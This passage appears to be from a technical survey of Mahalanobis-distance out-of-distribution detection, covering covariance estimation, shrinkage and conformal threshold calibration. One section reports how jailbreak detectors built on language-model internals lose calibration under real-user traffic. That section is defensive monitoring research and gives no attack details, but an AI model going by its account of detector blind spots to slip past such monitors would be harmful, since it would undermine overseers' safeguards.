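Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, encountered the gap when they tried to catch the false alarms of a finished cough classifier, which often mistook speech for coughing. They split 24,322 recordings into halves and fitted one Gaussian to the features of the coughs that the classifier had correctly detected in the first half. They then chose the distance threshold with the best F1 score on that same half. F1 combines precision, the share of reported coughs that are real, with recall, the share of real coughs that the system reports.

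| | Half used for the fit | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at a threshold of 39.5 | 82.0% | 34.3% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Recall | 71.1% | 21.3% |
| Average distance of detected coughs | 30.8 | 44.7 |

Solkhan and colleagues noted that the reference coughs lay closer to a centre computed from them, and concluded that distance thresholds do not transfer even between parts of one dataset. A more specific cause, too few coughs for so many features, can explain nearly the whole failure without any difference between the two halves. The distances here are unsquared, and fitted points have an average squared distance of $d$. Since $30.8^2$ is 949, the network probably has about 950 features or slightly more. The second half contained 1,899 correctly detected coughs, and the first half probably contained a similar number. With $d = 950$ and $n = 1{,}900$, the formula gives new coughs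 an average squared distance of about 1,905, or roughly 44 unsquared, which is almost what the study measured.

The ranking again remained much more reliable. On the second half, distance separated real coughs from false alarms with an AUROC of 86%. A threshold that kept 90% of the detected coughs would have removed 65% of the false alarms, although Solkhan and colleagues found that threshold using the labelled test recordings.

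### A second gap, from training the network

An engineer can correct for the first gap without any new data. Leaving point $i$ out of the fit changes its squared distance from $M_i$ to

$$M_{-i} = \frac{n\,M_i}{n-1-M_i}$$

This is exact for one Gaussian, and it turns a typical fitted distance of 2,000 into about 3,334 when $n = 5{,}000$. But it removes the point only from the Gaussian, so if the network also trained on that image, the network's weights still reflect the image.

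Neural collapse affects new images much less than training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained several kinds of image network on five datasets, continuing after the networks made no errors on the training images. They measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means. This ratio became very small on training images in many settings. On test images it was clearly larger and did not become negligible in any setting. Their long training runs without image augmentation probably produced a wider gap than most networks have. They also found that training on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 12,500 narrowed the gap, raising the ratio on training images and lowering it on test images.

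In a thousand dimensions, even a slight difference in spread between training images and new images matters. Suppose the fit has no estimation error, but new images deviate from their class means by 5% more than training images do. With 1,024 features, their squared distances are then about 10% larger and average about 1,129. A threshold of 1,100, meant to flag 5% of ID inputs, would flag about 72% of the new images. More training images would not help, because the fit already describes the training images correctly.

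Maciejewski and colleagues' results on real networks help separate the two gaps. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, they compared training and test distances using Welch's t, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. Averaged over the ten classes, t was 40.1 with a separate covariance for each class, 8.8 with a tied covariance and 8.9 with straight-line distance. Straight-line distance has no covariance to overfit, so most of its gap presumably comes from the network. Tying the covariance seems to have removed nearly all of the extra gap seen with separate covariances.

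The safest solution is to set aside some ID examples before training the network and use them in neither the training nor the Gaussian fit. These examples are then as new to the detector as future inputs, so a threshold set from their distances, as a quantile or by a conformal method, accounts for both the gap caused by training and the gap caused by fitting.

An operator can also fit the Gaussians to data that the network has not trained on. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* estimates the class means and tied covariance from the in-distribution validation set. This avoids the gap between fitted and new examples that comes from training the network, but not the gap that comes from fitting the Gaussians, which is larger if the validation set is small. The threshold therefore still needs a third set of examples.

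### Tied, diagonal and reduced covariances

Every way of reducing the amount of data needed makes the covariance simpler than it really is. The standard method already does this by tying the covariance, which means all classes share one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that tying multiplies the number of examples used to estimate the covariance by the number of classes, which can make an otherwise singular matrix invertible. CIFAR-100, for instance, has 500 training images per class, too few to give a class its own invertible covariance over 512 features. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) reports that a Mahalanobis detector performed severely worse on CIFAR-100 without the tied covariance, and attributes this to the small samples.

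A diagonal covariance goes further by keeping only the variance of each feature. It has $d$ entries instead of $d(d+1)/2$, and in the example with 2,000 features and 5,000 examples, the average squared distance for new points would be about 2,002 instead of 3,336. However, the detector then ignores correlations. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Under the full covariance, a deviation of $(2, 2)$, which fits the correlation, has a squared distance of 4.2, while $(2, -2)$, which goes against it, has a squared distance of 80. Under a diagonal covariance, both have a squared distance of 8.

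In Maciejewski and colleagues' experiments, neither simplification was reliably better. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100.

| ID and OOD data | Separate covariances | Tied | Diagonal | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.3% | 91.1% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
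| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 81.3% | 81.8% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 73.3% |

Tying the covariance across classes removed most of the gap between training and test distances but lowered detection on both near-OOD pairs, so a covariance can be stable to estimate and still have the wrong shape. However, these results come from two networks with unscaled features, and Müller and Hein found that the covariance helps mainly after scaling.

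Using fewer features sharply reduces the data needed, because the excess grows with $d^2$. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* keeps the directions that hold 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. With 5,000 examples, going from 2,000 features to 200 would cut the inflation from 67% to about 4%.

The discarded directions may be the ones that reveal OOD inputs, as Rippel and colleagues found in factory inspection. They also used the chi-square distribution to set thresholds meant to flag 0.3% of flawless items. With the few images available for each product, the detector flagged 99.8% of flawless items. Adding many altered copies of each image to the fit cut the rate to 13.5% for their smallest network. Dropping the directions with the last 1% of the variance cut it further to 5.8%, still about twenty times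 the target, but also lowered the AUROC from 93.2% to 90.3%.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage keeps every direction but moves the estimated variances towards their average:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Any $\rho$ above zero makes the matrix invertible, even with fewer examples than features. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates $\rho$ from the fitting data by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance estimate, so it needs no OOD examples.

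Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested shrinkage where data are very scarce. For example, a company setting up a chatbot may have only five example sentences for each kind of request. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five examples per class from a dataset called ROSTD, and then varied only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC rose from 85.0% with 60 sentences to 98.9% with 30,000, and most of the improvement came within the first 400. Five examples per class were enough for the network to learn useful features, but far too few to estimate the covariance well.

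In practice, an operator would not have the extra sentences, so Talur and colleagues compared covariance estimates that use only the five sentences per class. The table gives AUROC averaged over 20 random choices of examples. The energy score does not require fitting.

| Dataset | Examples in the fit | Maximum likelihood | Diagonal | Shrinkage, $\rho = 0.1$ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
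| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

Shrinkage makes the method usable with a few dozen examples, but hardly matters by 750. With ten examples per class on CLINC150, or 1,500 in all, it made no difference. The Ledoit–Wolf choice of $\rho$ did about as well as the fixed value. But the distance with shrinkage beat the energy score by at most 1.5 points, while results on the three smaller fits typically varied by about three points depending on which examples were randomly chosen. An operator with so little data might reasonably skip the fit.

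*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that shrinkage had a limited effect on the performance of Rippel and colleagues' detector, so how much shrinkage helps evidently depends on how scarce the data are.

Shrinkage can also hide real signals. Suppose the average variance is 1 and one direction has a true variance of 0.001. With $\rho = 0.1$, the detector uses a variance of about 0.101, so a deviation in that direction adds only about a hundredth as much to the squared Mahalanobis distance as it would under the true variance.

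### Letting classes differ a little

A compromise between one shared covariance and a thousand separate ones is to shrink each class's covariance towards the shared one. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, do this with a hierarchical Bayesian mixture. The model treats each class's covariance as a random draw centred on the shared matrix $\Sigma$, and estimates from the data how much the draws vary. Leaving out a small correction for the class mean, the resulting estimate for a class with $N_c$ examples is

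$$\frac{w\,\Sigma + N_c\,\hat\Sigma_c}{w + N_c}$$

The weight $w$ acts like a count of extra examples borrowed from the other classes. If $w$ were 1,000, a class with 50 images would take 95% of its covariance from the shared matrix, and one with 1,300 images would take 43%. Raising $w$ from a small value to a very large one moves the fit from nearly separate covariances for each class to the tied covariance.

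The model also assigns some probability to an unseen class, and its score compares the known classes with that one. Linderman and colleagues proved that with a tied covariance, this score is close to RMD when there are enough data and the classes are well separated. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the two scores' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 points.

There is good reason to let the covariances differ between classes. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of all pairs of ImageNet classes, using the 128 main directions of a vision transformer's features, and found larger differences than sampling error would produce. The table shows how letting the covariances differ affected AUROC on near and far OOD inputs.

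| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 85.4%, 90.2% | 58.9%, 69.3% | 79.0%, 92.6% |
| RMD | 89.8%, 92.4% | 80.2%, 83.0% | 80.0%, 92.6% |
| Mixture, full covariances | 90.6%, 93.5% | 79.2%, 81.2% | 70.7%, 86.3% |
| Mixture, diagonal | 89.1%, 90.9% | 79.2%, 82.9% | 80.6%, 90.9% |
| Mixture, diagonal with a scale per class | 88.3%, 90.7% | 78.1%, 79.3% | 81.0%, 90.7% |

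The full version scored about a point higher than RMD on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class and 512 features. On ImageNet, with about 1,280 images per class and 768 features, it scored more than nine points lower than RMD on near OOD. Linderman and colleagues attribute this to overfitting despite the shared prior, perhaps because a single number controls how far all the entries of a covariance matrix may vary. On ImageNet, the diagonal versions scored up to a point higher than RMD on near OOD and nearly two points lower on far OOD.

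The last row uses a scale factor for each class, because a class with more variance than average in one direction tended to have more in the others too. Müller and Hein found that scaling features to length one reduced related differences between classes, so this normalization may provide some of the same benefit using fewer resources. The full mixture stores a matrix for every class, about 590 million numbers for this network, while the diagonal versions need only a few numbers per feature and class.

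### Rare classes

A tied covariance helps rare classes, but each class mean is still estimated only from that class's examples. Even if the covariance is perfect, the error in the mean adds $d/N_c$ to the average squared distance of new members. With 1,024 features, this adds less than 1 for a class with 1,280 examples, but 102 for a class with ten. A threshold meant to flag 5% of ID inputs would flag about 70% of new members of a class with ten examples, and about 8% for a class with 100.

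The squared distances of the ten fitted examples do not reveal this problem. They average only 922, because the examples pull the mean towards themselves. The overall false alarm rate would not reveal it either, since a rare class contributes little to that rate.

The sample used for the fit may miss some rare kinds of ID input. If one input in 10,000 shows a familiar object in an unusual setting, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Whether the detector then accepts such inputs depends on how close their features are to those of ordinary members of the class.

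### Wrong labels and contaminated data

Mislabelled examples increase the estimated within-class variance in the directions that separate the classes. In Ren and colleagues' two-class simulation, for example, mislabelling 5% of each class would raise this variance in the first feature from 0.0625 to about 0.25 and move the means from −1 and +1 to −0.9 and +0.9. The OOD shift would then add about 17 to the squared distance instead of 64. The mislabelling would also change RMD, but not a Gaussian pooled over all classes.

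Unfamiliar inputs that slip into the fitting data teach the detector to tolerate others like them. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the data lies $u$ standard deviations from the mean, all on one side in one direction, and that the rest is clean. After the fit, the contribution of that shift to the squared distance is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,u^2}{1+\varepsilon u^2} \;<\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

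However extreme these inputs are, their excess is at most 99 with 1% contamination and 19 with 5%. With 1,024 features, the distances of ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of about 45, so at 5% the contaminating inputs would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary ones. Contamination scattered over many directions does less harm because each direction gets only a small part of it.

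Covariance estimators that resist outliers can worsen the effects of having too little data. Maciejewski and colleagues tried one, the minimum covariance determinant, which uses the most tightly packed subset of the data. On clean simulated data, it produced a larger gap between training and test distances than the ordinary estimate did, even with more than five examples per feature. They concluded that it is unsuitable for features of such high dimension.

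### When the training data are missing

An operator who downloads a trained network often can't get its training data, which may be private. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead extract a subspace from the final layer's weights, project each input's features onto it, and use the reconstruction error as the score. This score resembles ViM's residual, but uses weights in place of training features. They report leading performance without any training data. However, the weights indicate which directions matter to the classifier, not how much ID features vary along them, so a covariance matrix can't be computed from them.

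*Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing* (2023) instead synthesises images for each class to replace the missing photographs. It matches their statistics to the mean and variance of each channel over the training data, which many convolutional networks store in batch-normalisation layers. The premise comes from work on training one network to imitate another, where such images worked as well as natural ones. A covariance fit needs more from the images, because it also depends on correlations between channels, which the stored values don't include.

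Fresh examples of the intended inputs are a better-tested substitute. Bolluyt and Comaniciu applied three CLIP-type models to images of breast-tumour tissue. Given only written class names, the models classified 22% to 31% of the images correctly. Fitting class means and a tied covariance to labelled tissue images, with the low-variance directions removed, raised accuracy to between 81% and 84%. The same fit detected near-OOD medical images with an AUROC of 82% to 89% and far-OOD ones with at least 99.6%. The fitting data therefore don't have to be the network's training data, but the operator has to collect and label enough of them.

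### Language models and the choice of "in-distribution"

If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, almost any ordinary text or picture could have come from its training distribution, so testing for that is of little use. The operator has to decide what counts as in-distribution for the application and fit the Gaussians to examples of that. A bank might count questions about accounts as in-distribution for its assistant and a request for a poem as out-of-distribution, even though the assistant's language model was trained on many poems.

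The chatbot experiments by Ren et al. and Talur et al. follow this approach, but they use BERT and RoBERTa, modest-sized encoders that produce features for a whole sentence and suit a fixed list of classes.

A generative model computes a feature vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so fitting the detector requires choosing which vector to use or how to average them. The choice changes what the detector measures, since the last token's vector mainly serves to predict the next token. The model also has no obvious list of classes. Without labelled kinds of request, the Gaussians can only be fitted to the pooled data or to clusters within it.

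Such models also tend to have longer feature vectors. With 4,096 features, one covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and keeping the excess distance below a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1.9 million independent prompts. Tokens from the same prompt have related features, so they can't be counted as independent examples. Detectors for jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, need just as much data if they fit a full covariance to harmless prompts. With a few thousand prompts, a detector would need to shrink the matrix heavily or use far fewer directions, and it would need separate prompts to set the threshold.

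## Setting a threshold from in-distribution data alone

An engineer can set a threshold in three ways: calculate it from the distribution that distances follow when features are Gaussian, take it from the distances of held-out ID examples, or pick the value that best separates ID examples from a sample of expected OOD inputs. The calculation needs no extra data but gives the wrong false alarm rate on real features. Held-out examples give the right rate, within known limits, but leave the miss rate unknown. A sample of OOD inputs also helps with the miss rate, but only for inputs that resemble the sample.

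### A cutoff from theory

The chi-square cutoff of about 1,100 for 1,024 features assumes that the features are Gaussian, that the fit is exact, and that the detector uses a single Gaussian. The usual detector on a real network meets none of these conditions.

The cutoff of 1,100 also leaves little room for error, because it is only 7% above the average distance of 1,024. As the previous section showed, estimation error and the difference between training images and new ones both increase the distances of new inputs. Variation in feature length causes false alarms even when the average distance is nearly right. In the earlier example where the size of each input's deviation varies randomly by about 10%, the average distance rises by only 1%, but about 36% of ID inputs exceed the cutoff.

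Taking the smallest of 1,000 class distances has the opposite effect, since an input can lie closer to another class's mean than to its own. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

The chi-square distribution doesn't describe the newer scores either, because relative Mahalanobis distance is a difference between two related distances and Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that outlier detectors in general have no known distribution of scores for ordinary inputs, so they don't come with a threshold that limits false alarms.

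### The conformal threshold

The alternative is to measure the distances of ID inputs that are new to the detector. For a target false alarm rate $a$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ ID examples before training the network, and leave them out of the Gaussian fit too.
2. Compute the distance of each one and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Use as the threshold the distance with rank $k = \lceil (1-a)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
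4. Flag a new input if its distance is larger than the threshold.

With 1,000 examples and a target of 5%, $(1-a)(n+1)$ is 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st distance.

This is an application of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. If nothing distinguishes a new ID input from the 1,000 calibration examples, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 distances. The detector flags the input only if its distance is among the 50 largest, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

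The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. It holds whatever the shape of the features, the quality of the fit or the choice of score. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a thousand frames from ten videos followed by a frame from an eleventh are not, because frames from the same video resemble one another. Exchangeability also fails if the engineer has already used the calibration examples to fit the Gaussians or to choose between detectors.

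The same calculation can produce a p-value instead of a yes-or-no decision. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, treat OOD detection as a test of the hypothesis that an input is in-distribution. The p-value is then the probability that an ID input would look at least as suspicious as this one. Bates and colleagues estimate it from the calibration distances $M_i$:

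$$p(h) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : M_i \ge M(h)\}}{n+1}$$

If nine of 1,000 calibration distances are at least as large as the new input's distance, the p-value is 10/1,001, or about 1%. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most $a$ is the same as using the threshold above.

OOD inputs among the calibration examples raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why such contamination makes the standard p-values conservative. If 20 of the 1,000 examples are OOD and have very large distances, only 29 ID examples lie above the 951st distance, and the expected false alarm rate falls to 3.1%. The higher threshold also lets more OOD inputs through. With 50 such examples, the 951st distance belongs to an OOD input, and the detector flags almost nothing.

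### The rate for one calibration set

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds its detector on that. If the dataset happens to contain unusually small distances, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will flag more than 5% of in-distribution inputs for as long as the company uses that threshold.

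The true false alarm rate for one calibration set follows a known law. If distances vary continuously, the share of ID inputs below a randomly drawn ID distance is uniform between 0 and 1. The share below the $k$-th smallest of $n$ distances is then the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, which has a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. The false alarm rate is what remains above the threshold:

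$$\text{false alarm rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k)$$

For 1,000 calibration examples and a 5% target, the true rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, with a mean just under 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The true rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets and exceeds 5% for nearly half of them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested whether false alarm rates follow the predicted Beta distribution, using the extra images of SVHN. They split more than 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on all the other images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had nearly the parameters that the theory predicts.

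The table gives the arithmetic for a 5% target. Its last two columns are for a stricter threshold, which keeps the true rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

| Calibration examples | Rank used | True rate for 95% of sets | Stricter rank | Average rate at stricter rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 0.1% to 17.6% | none | – |
| 200 | 191 | 2.4% to 8.4% | 196 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 962 | 3.9% |
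| 10,000 | 9,501 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 9,537 | 4.6% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, based on a 10% target. Lower targets need more. The rank $k$ can't exceed $n$, so the smallest target $n$ examples can support is $1/(n+1)$. A 5% target needs at least 19 examples, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

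A calibration set of the minimum size gives a very unreliable threshold, because the threshold is then the largest distance in the set. For a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 999 examples, and about one such set in seven gives a true rate above 0.2%. An operator who receives a million in-distribution inputs a day would plan for 1,000 false alarms and might get more than 2,000.

The law is known in advance, so an operator can use it to decide how much data to collect. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) recommends this for robot controllers that must recognise unfamiliar conditions. Checking the result on test data adds further error, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. If a detector's true rate is exactly 5%, the rate measured on 500 test inputs has a standard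 deviation of about one percentage point.

### Thresholds that hold with chosen confidence

An operator who wants assurance about one particular calibration set can move the threshold up. The true rate exceeds the target only if the threshold lies below the true 95% point of the ID distances, which means that at most $n-k$ of the $n$ calibration distances lie above that point. Each lies above it with probability $a$, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. To be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, choose the smallest $k$ for which

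$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, a) \le n-k\big) \le \delta$$

With 1,000 examples, $a = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this gives rank 962 instead of 951, and the detector flags 3.9% of ID inputs on average. With 200 examples it flags only 2.5%, half the rate the operator was willing to accept, and so misses more OOD inputs. More calibration data therefore improves detection by allowing a threshold whose false alarm rate is closer to the target.

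The minimum sample sizes rise too. For 95% confidence, a 5% target needs 59 examples and a 0.1% target needs 2,995.

The calculation covers one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also give corrections that hold for all thresholds at once, so an operator can compare false alarm rates across thresholds before choosing one. Novello and colleagues applied one of these corrections to standard benchmarks, with 99% confidence that the false alarm rates are not underestimates. The correction typically lowered AUROC by one to two points. For Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC fell from 86.7% to 85.5%. Many published improvements are smaller than that, but a small difference between two scores can still be real because scores tested on the same images share much of their sampling error.

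### Why the miss rate stays unknown

Every threshold so far depends only on ID distances, so the guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, flagging 5% of ID inputs but missing 95% of OOD inputs.

Real scores do better, but we can't measure how much better from ID data alone. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) notes that on the OpenOOD benchmark, thresholds that accept 95% of ID inputs also accept 60% to 96% of OOD inputs, which the paper calls "false positives". *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) states more generally that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without some knowledge of the OOD inputs.

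### Why most flags can be wrong

The first section's example, in which only about one flag in eight was right, follows from a general formula. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector catches a share $D$ of those, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

The best NINCO result in Müller and Hein's study is 81.6% detection at a 5% false alarm rate. Even at those rates, 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD would produce about 82 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so about one flag in seven would be correct. If only 0.1% of inputs were OOD, about one flag in 62 would be correct.

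A better score hardly changes this. Even if the detector caught every OOD input at the same threshold, only about one flag in six would be right, because the 495 false alarms would remain. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. How many more depends on the shapes of the ID and OOD distance distributions. If both were Gaussian with equal variance, a detector that catches 81.6% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate would catch 48.8% at 0.5%. About half its flags would then be right.

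Whether it is acceptable for only one flag in seven to be correct depends on what each flag triggers. A person who spends ten seconds checking each flagged photograph can get through 577 flags in about an hour and a half, but if each flag stops a vehicle, the detector is probably unusable.

### Testing many inputs or many scores at once

An operator who processes inputs in batches can control the share of wrong flags directly. Statisticians call its expected value the false discovery rate. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

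$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m}$$

and flags the $i$ inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share $q$ of the flags is then wrong.

The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average over calibration sets, but that some other tests do not. One of these is Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a whole batch to test whether it contains any outliers. With a nominal error rate of 5% and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, it raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. If the calibration distances happen to be small, the p-values in the batch tend to be slightly too low, and the test adds up these small errors.

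Limiting the share of flags that are wrong can mean missing most OOD inputs when they are rare. In the Gaussian illustration with 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, keeping wrong flags to 10% of all flags would mean catching only about 15 of the 100. The p-value cutoff would be about 0.00016, and p-values that small require more than 6,000 calibration examples.

Knowing where OOD inputs tend to occur can recover some of the lost detections. For example, attacks on a computer network may cluster at certain hours, so an unusual input at one of those hours is more likely to be an attack. Standard conformal methods can't easily use this information, because treating some inputs differently from others breaks exchangeability. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) pairs each test input with an extra ID example and requires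 only that swapping the two makes no difference when both are ID. This method needs one extra example per test input, in addition to the calibration set.

A related problem arises when one input has several scores, such as Mahalanobis distances from several layers. Setting a 5% threshold on each of 11 scores and flagging an input that exceeds any of them could produce a false alarm rate as high as 55%. Magesh and colleagues convert each score to a conformal p-value, sort the $K$ p-values, and flag the input if, for any $i$,

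$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{a\,i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}$$

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate then stays below $a$ with a chosen confidence. With 11 scores, $\epsilon = 1$ and a 10% target, a p-value must be below 0.15% to trigger a flag on its own, which is impossible with fewer than 664 calibration examples.

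The experiments used 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images for fitting and 5,000 for calibration. At a 10% false alarm rate, a ResNet's penultimate-layer Mahalanobis score detected 82.8–91.0% of OOD images, depending on the OOD set. Combining it with distances from other layers, the energy score, and a score based on correlations between features raised the detection rate to 97.0–98.0%.

The measured false alarm rates stayed within the bound. But the calibration images came from the training set, and the pretrained networks had probably been trained on them, so the images were not strictly exchangeable with new ones. The method's large safety margin may have hidden the effect of this difference on the false alarm rates.

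### When legitimate inputs drift

Exchangeability also fails if ordinary inputs change after calibration. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on five jailbreak detectors. Four read a language model's internal signals, and one measures only how improbable the text is. None fits Gaussians as described here, but all need a threshold based on harmless prompts. The paper set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users.

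MTK, a detector that compares a prompt with stored harmless and harmful examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless real prompts, depending on the language model. These rates are too high to be due to chance, since with 200 calibration prompts and no drift the measured rate would rarely exceed about 9%. The small size of the calibration set alone doesn't explain them either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of real prompts.

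Part of the cause may be that Dolly also supplied some of MTK's stored harmless examples. The study excluded exact duplicates, but other Dolly prompts still got lower scores than real prompts, which made the threshold too low.

Recalibrating on about 1,000 real prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Recalibration also lowered detection. The results below show this for another detector, a logistic regression on the model's internal features, with detection rates averaged over 12 families of jailbreak.

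| Language model | False alarms, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | Detection, real-traffic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The detectors had not become worse at ranking prompts. The earlier detection rates were high partly because the thresholds flagged so many harmless prompts.

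A small change in the threshold can greatly affect how many attacks of one kind are detected. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 94.2% for a family of jailbreaks that add a suffix to a harmful request. It detected 11.4% of them at a measured false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of these prompts evidently scored just below the first threshold. Two calibration sets of 200 prompts each could easily produce thresholds that far apart.

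Drift can also occur within a single run. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained program lands on the Moon. Each episode lasted up to 500 steps, and a fault such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine began at step 166. The detectors scored every step. The Mahalanobis detector used the simulator's records rather than network features.

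Scores changed over time even in episodes without faults. For five of the detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, a late step had a higher score than an early one 64% to 68% of the time. Therefore, the steps of an episode are not exchangeable, and a threshold calibrated on all steps together would raise more false alarms late in an episode.

The choice of threshold also made the detector with the highest AUROC (87.4%) slower to raise an alarm than Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of only 64.9%. The first detector predicted the spacecraft's next state and measured the error. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the largest score on held-out clean data, the strictest level those data could support. Episodes continued for 334 steps after the fault began, and the detector took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm, counting episodes with no alarm as 334. Mahalanobis distance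 used a less strict threshold and took 108.9 steps.

A 5% false alarm rate per step is too high, since it means about 25 false alarms in a clean episode of 500 steps. An operator can instead record only the highest score from each clean episode and use it as one calibration example. If whole episodes are exchangeable, the conformal threshold then limits the share of clean episodes with any false alarm, even if scores drift within an episode. Because 500 steps now count as one example, a 5% target needs at least 19 held-out episodes, and a reliable threshold needs hundreds.

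### Sample OOD inputs and misclassified examples

One argument for using OOD examples is that a threshold chosen without considering misses may be badly placed. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) considered two ways to take misses into account. The first uses a sample of OOD images to pick the threshold that minimises the detection error, which is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. The second replaces the OOD images with held-out ID images that the classifier got wrong.

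The stand-ins worked fairly well for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Detection error rose from 11.6–12.4% to 11.8–12.5% with softmax confidence, and from 9.1–10.9% to 10.6–12.7% with a confidence score learned during training. The substitute threshold was stricter in every test, so it flagged more OOD images but also produced more false alarms.

This may not carry over to Mahalanobis distance. Both of their scores measure confidence, which tends to be low for misclassified and OOD images alike. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that Mahalanobis distance depends largely on directions the classifier ignores, so a misclassified image need not have a large distance. Misclassified images are also scarce. A network with a 4% error rate misclassifies only about 40 of 1,000 held-out images.

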